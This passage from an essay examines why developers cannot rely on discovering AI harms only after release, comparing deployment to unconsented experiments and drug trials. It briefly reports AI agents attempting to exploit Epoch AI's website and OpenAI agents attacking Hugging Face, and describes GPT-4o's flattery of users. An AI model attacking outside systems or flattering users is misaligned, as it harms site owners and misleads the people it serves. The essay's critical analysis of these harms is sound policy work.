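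People who don't use an AI system are sometimes best placed to report a problem with it. In late October 2026, agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during an evaluation. Epoch's November report did not name the models involved because Epoch couldn't verify which they were, so a developer reading it could not tell whether its own model was responsible. A shared system for passing on reports, like the one Longpre and colleagues want, could address this problem.

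### Harms that use reveals too late

Learning from use works best when a harm is visible, fairly frequent and reversible. GPT-4o's flattery was frequent and easy to see in screenshots, but it was only partly reversible. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it couldn't undo what users had done on the newer model's advice. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its internal numbers) for anyone to download can't even withdraw the model.

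Slow effects are harder to see. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot. They point out that an exchange can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Effects on society can be even harder to detect. Suppose 2% of people normally lose touch with most of their friends over two years, and heavy chatbot use raises this to 3%. The increase would not be visible in any conversation, and if nearly everyone uses chatbots, there may be nobody to compare them with.

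A company could keep a comparison group by choosing its first users at random and withholding the product from a second group. But it would have to wait two years and survey both groups about their lives, while competitors sold to everyone. The comparison would still miss some of the effect, because people who don't use chatbots can also lose friends who do.

If the first case of a harm is a catastrophe, detecting it comes too late for the people it kills. The 30 days in the earlier example would then be the time until the disaster. A company can look for smaller warnings, as aviation investigators do when they study near misses. OpenAI had such warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but didn't act on them in time. Some disasters may happen without warning. So the more severe and irreversible a possible harm is, the less a developer can rely on discovering it after release, and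 the stronger the evidence of safety it needs beforehand.

### Users as test subjects

A company that learns from harm after release is experimenting on its users. People in a drug trial agree to take part, doctors monitor them, and an independent committee can recommend stopping the trial. ChatGPT's users had none of these protections when OpenAI updated the chatbot in April 2025. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle.

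People who defend learning from use can reply that testing can't remove every risk, so somebody has to be the first to use any new product. Drug regulators also accept some remaining risk. A trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 50,000, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it. A company that releases a model without monitoring it exposes users to the same risks as a company that does monitor, but learns less from them.

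This reply is convincing for harms that only widespread use could reveal. It doesn't apply to the flattery in GPT-4o, because OpenAI knew of that risk and could have tested for it. It is also no answer to people who were harmed by a product they never chose to use, such as the girls at the Spanish school.

Asking for volunteers deals with part of the objection, but children can't properly consent and people in distress may not volunteer. They would first use the model when the company releases it to everyone. A company that relies on volunteers therefore needs to monitor the model closely after the full release and be ready to withdraw it as quickly as OpenAI withdrew its update.
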